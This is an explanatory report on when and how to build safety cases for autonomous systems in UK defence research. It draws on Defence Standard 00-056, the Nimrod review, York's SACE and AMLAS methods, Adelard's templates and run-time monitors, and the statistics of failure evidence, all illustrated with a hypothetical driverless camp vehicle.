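# When safety cases and assurance lifecycles apply to autonomous systems in defence research

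## What is a safety case, and why is its timing a question for defence research?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Regulators of railways and nuclear plants rely on safety cases, and the UK Ministry of Defence uses them for aircraft, ships and other complex equipment. A safety case may be a few pages long for a low-risk item or fill a document archive. Writing one is part of assurance, the work that gives people justified confidence that a system has a required property.

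A research laboratory has to decide how much of a safety case to build before it knows whether anyone will field the system. Suppose a team has built a driverless ground vehicle to test a new way of navigating. The sponsor may drop the project within a year, or the Army may want fifty of the vehicles in three. If the team builds a full safety case now, it may well spend the money on a machine that nobody fields and whose design will change anyway. If it builds nothing, it still has to run next month's trial without hurting anyone, and a successful project may reach the Army with no record of why the vehicle behaves as it does. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry's research arm, warned in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that without enough assurance, people use a system while it is still unsafe, or use it so late that they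 miss the benefit.

Current policy leaves less time between experiments and front-line use. In a letter to all staff in June 2026, the defence secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff and three other leaders of the department promised a clear route for turning successful local experiments into capabilities across defence (Ministry of Defence, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, 2026). They also set up a taskforce whose aims include swarms of uncrewed systems. The think tank CSIS, in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), judged that recent reforms have made British procurement faster without necessarily dealing with what is peculiar to AI. A team that plans to write its safety argument after the research ends may no longer have the time it was counting on.

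### Claim, argument and evidence

British defence contracts use the definition in the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), better known as Defence Standard 00-056. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that gives "compelling, comprehensible and valid" grounds for calling a system safe "for a given application in a given environment". "Safe" means free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safety case does not have to show that harm is impossible. For research, the most important part of the definition is its last phrase, which means that a safety case can cover a vehicle only for a particular job in a particular place.

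A safety case has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For example, a hypothetical 300 kg driverless vehicle will drive for three days on part of a military range, at up to 5 metres per second. One claim in its safety case is that the vehicle stays inside the trial area.

The team starts with a geofence, software that compares the vehicle's satellite position with a stored boundary and applies the brakes at the line. The vehicle stopped in all 200 test approaches, at various speeds and angles. At 95% confidence, these results only support a failure rate below about 3/200, or 1.5% per approach. So the team adds a cut-off, a radio switch that an observer can use to remove power from the wheels and brake the vehicle. It has worked in all 300 tests, which puts its failure rate below about 1%. If the geofence and the cut-off fail independently, the chance that both fail on one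 approach is below roughly 0.015 × 0.01 = 0.00015, or one approach in about 6,700.

The safety argument now depends on the two safeguards working independently, and the team needs a fault analysis to justify that claim. The engineers look for any single fault that would defeat both safeguards and find one in the satellite receiver, which supplies the vehicle's position to both the geofence and the observer's map display. If that position drifts by 40 metres, the geofence does not apply the brakes, and the display still shows the vehicle inside the boundary. The team therefore moves the observer to a tower with a direct view of marker posts. It also calculates how far the vehicle could overrun the boundary. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle would travel 10 metres during a two-second human reaction, then another 5²/(2 × 2.5) = 5 metres while braking at 2.5 metres per second squared. A rule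 that keeps everyone 60 metres back from the boundary leaves a wide margin beyond this 15-metre overrun.

Two test reports without an argument connecting them would not have exposed the shared receiver. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, wrote in its February 2019 article *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* that evidence without argument is meaningless, whatever its quality or quantity. The Ministry of Defence also requires contractors to supply diverse evidence, so that an error in one item does not invalidate the whole argument, and to use engineering methods that can find counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim. Dstl's rule of thumb is that a team that has found no negative evidence has probably not looked hard enough.

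Arguments also differ in strength. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure for its project teams, ranks deductive arguments above inductive ones and puts expert judgement last. The overrun distance follows by deduction from speed, reaction time and braking. The geofence result is inductive because it generalises from 200 tested approaches to untested ones. The claim that the engineers found every shared fault rests on their judgement, so a reviewer should examine it most closely. The procedure also separates the safety case, the whole body of argument and evidence, from the safety case report, which summarises the case and the progress of the safety work at one moment. People often call the report the safety case, and then assume that the argument is complete once the report is written.

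### How safe is safe enough?

The UK Ministry of Defence commits to making every identified risk to life both tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Risk to life is the military term for the chance that an activity kills someone, whether or not that person takes part in it, and the ministry's standard also includes injuries. Tolerability sets an upper limit on the risk. Even below that limit, ALARP means a team must take a further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

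The Ministry sorts risks into three bands, following the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Where a risk is broadly acceptable, a team can show ALARP by keeping to current codes, standards and good practice. Where a risk is tolerable only if ALARP, the team must follow good practice and then keep adding measures until the next one would be grossly disproportionate. An intolerable risk must be reduced whatever the cost, so a risk can be ALARP and still be too high to accept.

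A second observer for the driverless vehicle costs a few days' wages, so the team should hire one. A new braking system at £2 million, for three days of driving near six trained staff, would be out of all proportion to the reduction in risk. Spread over 500 vehicles that will drive among soldiers and civilians for fifteen years, the same £2 million comes to £4,000 a vehicle, which the Army might well have to pay. The two cases differ in what Dstl describes as exposure, which grows with the number of systems and the time they spend in use. An ALARP judgement made for a trial therefore does not carry over to service, even when the machine is identical. The laboratory's contractor also cannot make the judgement alone. Under the standard, only an accountable person, someone with the authority to take safety decisions about the activity, can decide that a risk is ALARP and tolerable. The safety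 case exists to support that decision.

### Autonomy, operating conditions and maturity

Autonomy weakens an assumption behind much of this reasoning, that engineers can say in advance what a machine will do. The Ministry of Defence's policy *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that takes high-level goals from people, perceives its surroundings and chooses among several courses of action without depending on human oversight and control, although a human may still be watching. An automated system may need just as little attention, but it performs only pre-programmed actions. A drone that flies a list of waypoints is automated, while one that is told to search a valley and works out its own route around the weather is autonomous. The Ministry treats the difference as a continuum, and real machines mix the two.

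Machine learning is common in such systems but is not part of the Ministry's test. A planner that follows written rules can be autonomous if it composes its own course of action. The safety case must account for individual actions that may be unpredictable even when the overall activity is predictable. Dstl notes that the ability to respond to the unexpected makes these systems both valuable and hard to assure. Odd behaviour in an automated vehicle is a fault, but in an autonomous vehicle it may be a sensible response to something the engineer missed. The Ministry of Defence therefore requires an analysis of each surprise to determine whether it is part of the design or counts against the safety claim. With machine-learned components, engineers may also be unable to trace a requirement to the software that is supposed to meet it, and must then find other arguments that it is met.

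Engineers cannot list every action an autonomous system might take, so they put much of their effort into limiting the conditions in which it acts. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system, or a component of it, is designed and shown to work. For the driverless vehicle, it might be dry gravel, daylight, slopes under ten degrees and no pedestrians. The Ministry of Defence requires tests across the whole domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. It also requires a demonstration that the AI behaves safely when its inputs fall outside the domain. Users must monitor the surroundings to make sure the system stays within the domain. For equipment bought on the civilian market, project teams must also identify what military use adds, above all an adversary who wants the system to fail.

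The domain specifies what "a given environment" means and shows where research evidence applies. A thousand hours of testing on dry gravel support a claim about dry gravel but provide very little evidence about a wet village street at night. If a laboratory never recorded its test conditions, it cannot show which claim its hours support.

Research managers usually describe progress on a different scale, technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1, where researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, where the system has been proven in real use. At around level 4 the technology works in a laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic surroundings such as a test range, and at level 7 it works in operational surroundings. The scale measures maturity, which has no simple relation to danger. A heavy vehicle at level 5 can kill a bystander more easily than a small, proven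 sensor at level 9. A trial at a low TRL therefore still needs safety work, though it is reasonable to expect little evidence at that stage. The Ministry of Defence applies its AI policy to research at every TRL, in proportion to the maturity and nature of the application.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

The failure of a safety case did much to shape British rules on who is accountable for risk. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. All 14 people aboard died. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

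In December 2007 the defence secretary, Des Browne, appointed the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and much of his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), concerned paperwork. The aircraft had a safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry's Nimrod project team had drawn up between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to passages of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, and Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for thirty years.

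In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped write its safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The case left 40% of the risks open or without proper mitigation, including the one that proved fatal. Officials signed it off during a slide presentation. He found similar habits in military safety cases generally, and called the result "paper safety". Consultants wrote very long cases that gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and they tried to show that a platform was safe instead of looking for reasons it might not be.

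In the Review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss. That is a judgement about what would have happened, but it is well founded, since the pipe and the fuel had been close together for decades and a competent hazard analysis looks for that. It does not prove that safety cases prevent accidents in general. The Nimrod evidence also suggests that a long and expensive safety case can be worse than an acknowledged gap, because people stop looking for hazards.

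The reforms that followed created the Defence Safety Authority, an independent regulator and accident investigator, and introduced the duty holder, according to the fourth issue of the Ministry of Defence's "White Book" on system safety. A duty holder is a named person who is personally accountable for the risk to life from an activity, including risk to the public, and who must make sure that the risk is ALARP and tolerable. Aviation also acquired its own regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. It explains that an aircraft or a ship is too complex for a simple risk assessment, and that a duty holder needs a safety case to understand how the risks add up and interact.

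The Ministry did not adopt all of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. He wanted to stop industry from writing safety cases, rename them "risk cases", and replace their formal definition with a short one about reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP. Fourteen years after the Review, the standard kept the old name and a structured-argument definition, and contractors still write safety cases under it. His influence is easier to see in how the Ministry wants people to use them. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 7* (2026), the current policy on equipment safety, calls for cases that are proportionate to the risk, that operators understand, and that users review at least every two years.

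### A safe trial, useful evidence and a safe system

A laboratory has to work out which safety question it faces, because people in research programmes say "we need a safety case" when they mean any of three things, each of which calls for different work.

| Purpose | Claim | What the driverless vehicle's team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Making a trial safe today | These runs, on this range, with these people, expose nobody to unacceptable risk | Boundary, observers, cut-off, safe distances, emergency plan |
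| Gathering evidence for a later approval | The results apply to a design that the Army might buy | Records of each hardware and software version, planned coverage of the operational design domain, logs of failures as well as successes |
| Showing that the system is safe in service | Soldiers can operate, maintain, store and dispose of the vehicle at tolerable risk | A complete argument, with training, maintenance, operating limits and monitoring in use |

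Official guidance covers these differences, but across several documents. The Ministry of Defence says a safety case should show that any current activity, including a trial, can go ahead safely, and it treats the case for entry into service as a later development. It also tells project leaders to consider whether test and evaluation needs a safety case separate from the one for normal use. The Military Aviation Authority distinguishes an early argument that a design is capable of being safe from a later judgement that the system is safe, and it ties stages of the case to milestones in between.

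Confusing safety during trials with safety in service can lead to two mistakes. A team that has run forty trials without an accident may start to regard its vehicle as safe, when the trials were safe because the range was empty and an alert observer was watching from a tower. This repeats the Nimrod assumption, with weeks of good luck instead of thirty years. The opposite mistake is to demand proof of safety in service before the first trial. Much of that proof can come only from trials, so the demand prevents the team from gathering it. The team can protect people with distance and a cut-off switch long before it can vouch for the navigation software.

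Evidence for a later approval is the easiest of the three to neglect, because the trial can go ahead just as well without it. The Military Aviation Authority uses the term "apologetic" safety case for one begun after the design is final, when engineers assemble the best argument that the surviving evidence allows, whether or not it proves the claim. By then, changing the design is expensive. A decade after the Nimrod Review, the Authority's audits still found that people poorly understood how to develop and use a robust case, especially when acquiring new aircraft. The Ministry of Defence therefore wants the case to start as early in acquisition as possible, so that the intended argument can shape the safety requirements and the test plan. That advice suits a project with a buyer and a delivery date. The driverless vehicle has neither yet, so its team has to decide how much of the argument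 is worth writing when there may never be a customer.

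## What does full assurance of an autonomous system involve?

The team behind the driverless vehicle needs to know how large a finished safety argument is before it can decide how much of one to write. Suppose the Army does want the vehicle, to carry stores around a camp on roads and mown grass at up to 5 metres per second. Soldiers on foot will cross its path, and there will be no observer with a cut-off switch, so the vehicle must stop for people by itself. Most of the assurance work is making that requirement precise, meeting it, and showing a duty holder that the vehicle will keep meeting it.

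The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed methods for doing this. It has eight stages containing 31 activities. York first issued the guidance in 2022, and version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the last stage. SACE assumes that the project already has a conventional safety process for things like brakes, batteries and wiring, and it adds the work that autonomy requires. At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in an argument pattern, a reusable structure of claims with blanks for the details of their system. The completed patterns together form the safety case.

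| Stage | What the team produces | Where the results go |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A description of what the vehicle does by itself, the conditions it works in and the situations it will meet | Stages 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the vehicle's decisions and a checked list of those that could hurt someone | Stage 3 |
| 3. Safe operating concept | Safety requirements for the whole vehicle, with tighter limits for use after a failure | Stages 4, 5 and 8 |
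| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each subsystem and component | Stages 5 and 8 |
| 5. Design | The design, a log of the main decisions and an independent review | Stage 6, then stage 4 at the next level of detail |
| 6. Hazardous failures | An analysis of how this design could fail dangerously, with remedies | Back to stages 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7. Operation outside the context | Rules for recognising the edge of the permitted conditions, and a plan for what happens beyond it | Stage 8 and the safety case |
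| 8. Verification | A strategy, a plan, a log and the results | The safety case |

In a real project, the engineers repeat stages 4, 5 and 6 for the vehicle, then for subsystems such as sensing, then for components such as a camera. At any stage, they may also have to return to an earlier one. The method has 36 different outputs, and the team produces new versions of several of them at each level of the design.

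### From "stop for people" to 15 metres

In stage 1 the team writes an operational domain model, York's broader term for the operational design domain. Choosing the level of detail is difficult. An entry such as "people" omits differences that affect what a camera detects. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus, whose model should list children and adults separately. In a camp, a soldier may be standing, crouching beside a wheel or lying in the grass, in camouflage or a reflective vest. Six postures, five kinds of clothing, four light levels, four kinds of weather and five surfaces make 2,400 combinations. The team also writes down scenarios, such as a soldier stepping out from behind a parked lorry. No list of scenarios for an open environment can be complete, so experienced users review the team's list and the engineers compare it with records from real driving.

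In Stage 2, the engineers examine each decision the vehicle has to make. They compare the true state of the world with the state the software has registered, and work out where each choice would lead.

| Person in the path? | Software registers a person? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep going | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Slow down | Collision at lower speed |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Safe for the person, but the vehicle may block the road |
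| Yes | No | Keep going | Collision |
| No | Yes | Stop | A vehicle behind may run into it |
| No | No | Keep going | Safe |

A team that thought only about hitting pedestrians could easily miss the hazard of the vehicle stopping when nobody is in its path. The engineers record each hazardous scenario without its cause and look for causes later. If a soldier is in the path and the vehicle keeps its speed, the scenario is the same whether the camera or the route planner was at fault.

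Stage 3 produces the requirement that the vehicle shall stop at least 2 metres short of any person in its path. Hawkins and colleagues want requirements at this stage to describe behaviour that an onlooker could see, so the team leaves out cameras and brakes. The team then calculates how far away the vehicle must detect a person. On wet ground the vehicle brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, so from 5 metres per second it needs 5²/(2 × 1.5) = 8.3 metres to stop. It covers another 2.5 metres in the half second that the software and brakes take to respond. With the 2-metre gap the total is 12.8 metres, and the team sets the detection distance at 15 metres. The safety case now assumes the wet braking rate and the half-second response time, and somebody has to check both.

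The team also decides what the vehicle should do when something breaks. If the long-range sensor fails and the remaining one reaches only 4 metres, the vehicle can still return at 1.5 metres per second, because at that speed it needs 0.75 metres to respond, 0.75 to brake and 2 as a safety margin. York calls this tighter set of conditions a reduced operating domain.

SACE does not define how safe is safe enough, so the team has to supply that definition. In British defence, it would start from the duty holder's judgement that the risk is tolerable and ALARP. Civilian projects have less guidance. Hawkins and colleagues cite a Law Commission consultation that offered three ways of comparing a self-driving car with a human driver, none of which won majority support.

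In stage 4 the engineers divide the half second among the parts: 0.3 seconds for the camera and detector, 0.1 for the planner and 0.1 for the brakes. They must also explain why the smaller requirements together still capture the intent of the original. A detector could meet a requirement to "report upright human figures within 15 metres", and the vehicle could still run over a soldier who is lying down.

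The design in stage 5 has to cope with surprises as well as known faults, and engineers usually add redundancy. A second identical camera helps little, since low sun blinds both. In stage 6 the team searches for such failures with guidewords, which are prompts from the long-established HAZOP technique. For a detector, "less" means it reports fewer people than are there, and "part of" means it registers only some of a person. Hawkins and colleagues suggest adding "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks right. After finding the low-sun problem, the team adds a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Lidar has its own weaknesses, such as heavy rain, so the team repeats the analysis.

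If heavy rain is outside the permitted conditions, the vehicle must recognise it, which is the subject of stage 7. No sensor directly measures whether rain is too heavy for lidar, so the vehicle needs a stand-in. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car that uses the threshold for fast windscreen wiping, which is acceptable because that threshold is below the real limit. The engineers test the vehicle as it approaches the boundary, crosses it and comes back, and they make sure that it does not switch repeatedly between modes in showery weather. They also need a plan for what the vehicle does once it has crossed the boundary. For this vehicle, slowing down and stopping off the road is a better plan than handing control to a human. According to the same guidance, drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steady the steering of an automated car after taking over, and at 5 metres per second the vehicle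 would travel 175 metres in that time.

Verification, in stage 8, combines methods with different weaknesses. Physical tests use the real vehicle but cover few of the 2,400 combinations. Simulation can cover many more, but the team must show that simulated rain affects a simulated camera as real rain affects a real one. Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of the system always has some property, but the proof applies to the vehicle only as far as the model matches it. The vehicle's team might formally verify the braking logic, simulate most of the weather and drive at moving dummies on a test track. It has to justify this mix of methods in writing before it starts.

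All this covers a single vehicle until it enters service. SACE does not cover managing safety after that point, the extra risks of several autonomous systems working together, or legal and ethical questions. A laboratory developing a swarm would therefore need substantial assurance work beyond SACE.

### The machine-learned detector

SACE also does not cover building components. When engineers assign a safety requirement to a machine-learned component, they can use York's companion method, AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues first published in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS applies to offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before use. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS safety requirements always concern the model's performance and robustness.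 The method has six stages, which would apply to the vehicle as follows.

1. Scoping: the team carries over from SACE the detector's task, which is to report people up to 15 metres ahead within 0.3 seconds, and the conditions it will face.
2. Safety requirements: the engineers turn that task into measurable targets, such as finding at least 99 people in 100 at that distance, whatever their posture, clothing or lighting.
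3. Data management: they collect and label images from the camp and places like it, and justify the choice.
4. Model learning: they train the detector and record why they chose this type of model and these settings.
5. Model verification: they test it on images that played no part in training.
6. Model deployment: they install it on the vehicle's own computer and check that it still meets its targets there.

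Each stage adds to a safety argument for the component, which then becomes part of the argument for the vehicle. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's pedestrian emergency braking system, reports 34 items of safety evidence from the AMLAS process. A single detector can generate nearly as many documents as SACE lists for the entire vehicle. Findings about the component can also change decisions about the vehicle. If the detector is reliable only to 9 metres, the team must go back to stage 3 of SACE and cut the top speed to about 3.9 metres per second. York has since combined SACE, AMLAS and a method for ethical assurance into what it calls the BIG argument, as the Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World-first comprehensive safety argument to assure AI* explains.

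Much of the effort goes into preparing data. A random week of camp footage contains thousands of people walking and perhaps nobody lying in the road, so the team has to stage the rare cases and include more of them than the vehicle would meet in use. The team also has to check the labels, because a bounding box that cuts off a crouching soldier's legs trains the model on the wrong outline.

### Adelard's templates for defence

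Dstl commissioned Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), at the London safety consultancy Adelard, to write argument templates for autonomous systems with machine-learned parts. One of their two use cases, an autonomous transport that carries equipment over roads and grass, closely resembles the camp vehicle. The other is a surveillance drone. They assumed that neither system would be armed, and admitted that such modest cases reflect how hard it is to justify the safety of machine learning at all.

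York's methods mainly describe what work to do, while Adelard's templates focus on what a team must be able to claim. The overall claim that the system is acceptably safe depends on the safety requirements being right and on the system meeting them both at deployment and afterwards.

The hazard analysis template has six supporting claims. Three are that the analysis used suitable risk criteria, a suitable process and competent people. The other three are that it found every relevant scenario, credible cause and potential safety measure. None of these claims is specific to autonomy, but autonomy makes them harder to support. Military risk criteria treat people involved in an activity differently from bystanders, and it is unclear which group a camp cook belongs to when the vehicle has no driver. The criteria also require a likelihood, such as one death in a given number of years, but tests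 of a person detector measure the percentage of people it finds in a set of images.

That mismatch also affects the template for the machine-learned component. Its argument combines evidence from development (a suitable algorithm, adequate data, a sound training process) with evidence from real and simulated trials. Suppose the detector misses a person in 10% of images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in five images in a row would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. But a soldier under a camouflage net looks much the same in all five, so a detector that misses the soldier once is likely to do so again. The team therefore has to count each encounter with a person as a single test, and gathering enough evidence takes far more testing. In 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues gave an example of a claim that was plausible at the time, that a tracker identifies 80% of pedestrians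 who are visible for at least one second. Detectors have improved since then, but the team still has to translate a good score on images into a claim about encounters.

### How a run-time monitor works

Adelard's main answer to weak evidence about a learned component is to trust it less. A run-time monitor is a simpler function that checks the complex one and takes over when a limit is close. On the camp vehicle, the learned detector and the planner control the driving. The monitor is a small program, with written rules and no machine learning, that reads the lidar and calculates whether the vehicle can still stop in the space ahead. It needs 0.2 seconds to act, so at full speed on wet ground it allows 1 metre to respond, 8.3 metres to brake and a 2-metre margin, or 11.3 metres in total. If the lidar picks up an object in the path at 11.5 metres and the vehicle is not already braking, the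 monitor cuts the power and applies the brakes. It does not normally need to intervene, because when the detector registers a person at 15 metres, the vehicle is braking by 12.5 metres.

Adelard calls this kind of check on the system's behaviour a behaviour guard. An environment guard checks for conditions outside the permitted ones, for example with a light sensor or a rain gauge. A health guard checks for signs of trouble in the learned component. One technique repeatedly alters the parts of an image that most affect the detector's answer and counts how often the answer stays the same. If small changes often flip the answer, that is a sign that the detector is unreliable. Recovery can mean slowing down, steering away, halting or returning to the start.

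A monitor can reduce the number of tests the team needs. Suppose the duty holder can accept one missed person in 10,000 encounters. To show this with 95% confidence for the detector alone, the team would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss. With a monitor, the team might show in 300 encounters each that the detector and the lidar rule miss no more than about 1 person in 100. If they fail independently, both will miss the same person no more than about once in 10,000 encounters.

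Heavy rain can invalidate that calculation. Suppose half of each system's misses happen in heavy rain, which accounts for 2% of encounters. Each system then misses one person in four in heavy rain. The chance that both miss is roughly 0.02 × 0.25² + 0.98 × 0.0051² = 0.0013, or one encounter in about 780. Keeping the vehicle parked in heavy rain reduces that chance to about one in 38,000, provided the rain gauge works. Bloomfield and colleagues make the same point with five sensors that are each right 90% of the time. A majority vote is right 99.1% of the time, but only if the sensors' errors are independent, and they think some dependence is more likely.

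Monitors have other weaknesses. The lidar rule cannot tell a soldier from a bush, so the vehicle will sometimes stop for bushes. If the monitor's thresholds are too tight, the vehicle will stop so often that it becomes useless or endangers the lorry behind, and if they are too loose, the monitor will act too late. The approach also works only where a simple rule can define behaviour that is both safe and useful, such as "able to stop in the space ahead". No comparable rule exists or seems close for a vehicle that must decide whether an approaching crowd is hostile.

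### When the vehicle changes

The safety case has to change with the vehicle. By the first winter the team will probably want to retrain the detector on people in snow. Adelard's template for change over time contains three claims: those responsible have agreed suitable changes, the engineers carry them out and deploy them correctly, and the organisation has a working system for managing change. For the snow update, the team would repeat the old tests to check that the new detector still finds everyone the old one found. It might then install the update on two vehicles before the other forty-eight, although both versions would then be operating in the same camp. Delaying the update can also be dangerous if the old detector misses people in snow and the vehicles stay in use.

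After each update, someone also has to go back through the documents to find which claims it affects. Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *ACCESS*, argue that safety cases for autonomous systems need to evolve during operation with little human effort. They found that engineers still do most of the inspection and change tracking by hand, and built software to automate some of it. For now, if a laboratory retrains its model every fortnight, its safety case will probably lag behind the system.

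### Do safety cases hide bad news?

All of this work could still end in another failure like Nimrod. The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, though other researchers date it to 2011) examined how regulators use them. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), her central objection is confirmation bias, because people who must argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. An engineer asked to show that the vehicle stops for people will naturally film it stopping, and nobody gets a budget to look for cases where it hits someone.

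Independent review is the traditional remedy, but reviewers may share the bias. In a 2014 exchange on an engineers' mailing list, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae reported Leveson's view that a safety case draws the regulator into its authors' way of thinking, when the regulator should be their adversary. Peter Ladkin asked in reply why, if the bias is so serious, it does not cripple civil aviation, where company engineers check designs on the regulator's behalf. The question is fair, but aviation also has detailed technical rules to check designs against, while autonomous vehicles have few.

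People who build safety cases largely accept that confirmation bias is a risk. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cited research showing that a case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce. In 2020, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, two of whom also worked on both York methods, rejected some of the criticism because it assumed that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but they agreed that the risk of confirmation bias is credible. The useful question is therefore whether a method can make people look for evidence that a system is unsafe.

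Adelard addresses this with defeaters, which are recorded reasons why a claim might be false or inadequately supported. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, while an undercutting defeater weakens the grounds for believing the claim without showing that it is false. In 2020, Bloomfield and colleagues held two workshops where experts from the Ministry of Defence, Dstl and elsewhere challenged draft arguments. Bloomfield's team turned the results into tables of doubts and possible remedies. The table for the camp vehicle might begin like this.

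| Defeater | Kind | Response | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector missed a soldier under a camouflage net at dusk | Rebutting | No driving at dusk until a retrained detector passes the same trial | Other nets, other patterns |
| Few training images show people lying down | Undercutting | Stage and label more, and test this posture separately | Postures that nobody thought to stage |
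| Long grass hides a person from both camera and lidar | Undercutting | Keep the vehicle on roads and mown grass | Someone has to keep mowing |
| The half-second response time came from a computer on a bench | Undercutting | Measure it on a hot, fully loaded vehicle | A software update may slow it down |

A defeater that the team cannot fully resolve may stay in the safety case. The duty holder then sees the doubt next to the claim and can accept it, restrict the vehicle or pay for more tests. This improves on the Nimrod safety case, which officials signed off with many risks still open.

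In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) built a fuller method around the same idea. They regard outside reviewers as a good defence against bias, but note that reviews are usually occasional and mostly happen near the end. Their framework builds challenge into each step. Wherever possible, the smaller claims must logically guarantee the larger one, which exposes hidden assumptions. For example, the argument "we have dealt with each hazard, so the vehicle is safe" holds only if the list of hazards is complete, and that claim needs its own evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend a countercase, a deliberate attempt to argue that the system is unsafe.

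They weigh evidence by asking how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure they describe compares the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, P(e | c), with its probability if the claim is false, P(e | ¬c):

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

For example, a detector that is claimed to find people lying down might pass a test of 1,000 images with a pass mark of 97%, even though only 20 of the images show anyone lying down. A good detector might pass with probability 0.95. One that missed all 20 could still score 98%, so it might pass with probability 0.90. The measure, which is the difference between these probabilities divided by their sum, is 0.05/1.85, or about 0.03, so the test provides almost no evidence for the claim. The measure is 0.90 for a test with 300 dummies lying on the ground that a good detector passes with probability 0.95 and a bad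 one with probability 0.05.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool for judging test results that engineers had validated on an earlier version of a system. If the requirements have since changed, that validation has a weight of zero without further information. A laboratory that hopes to reuse last year's prototype results could be in the same position.

The paper mostly advises against putting actual numbers into the formula and suggests ratings such as low, medium and high. That caution is wise, because *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method for calculating confidence in a safety argument would give trustworthy results when practitioners use it. There is also little evidence that defeaters reduce bias. Adelard's workshops showed that experts can produce a long list of doubts when asked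 to, but they did not compare teams that used defeaters with teams that did not. The people who write a case can also fill the table with doubts they already know how to answer, so someone with no stake in the project should write some of the entries. SACE already calls for an independent reviewer of the design, from another organisation if the risk is high.

Assurance 2.0 also lets engineers mark the gaps in an unfinished argument. Where a step does not yet hold, the engineer adds a supporting claim that amounts to "something missing here" and leaves it without evidence. A research team could draft the whole argument for the camp vehicle this way within a few weeks, with most of its claims still unsupported, and see which of them next month's trial could help to support.

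## When is the cost of assurance worth paying during research?

In a few weeks, a team can draft a safety argument that still has gaps. Filling the gaps takes much longer, because many of the claims concern failures that must be very rare, and observing one takes a great deal of driving.

### Why the evidence is expensive

Suppose the camp vehicle fails dangerously at a constant average rate of r times an hour. Divide t hours of driving into n short intervals. The chance of a failure in any one interval is about rt/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the intervals shrink. If the true rate were r or worse, the vehicle would have at most that chance of a clean run. To claim with confidence C that the rate is below r, the team needs a run so long that this chance is no more than 1 − C:

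e^(−rt) = 1 − C, so t = −ln(1 − C) / r

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The same 3 gave the limit of 3/200 in the geofence test.

| Claim about dangerous failures, at 95% confidence | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle driving day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 0.015 an hour | 200 | 8 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
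| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 3,000,000 | 342 years |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure of 3 million hours for one failure in a million hours, and 4.6 million hours for 99% confidence. Two hundred hours of driving, which is a lot for a research project, only rules out a vehicle that fails more often than about once every 67 hours. No duty holder could accept that rate among soldiers on foot. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot show it. Even with all fifty vehicles driving day and night, the Army would need almost seven years to reach 3 million hours.

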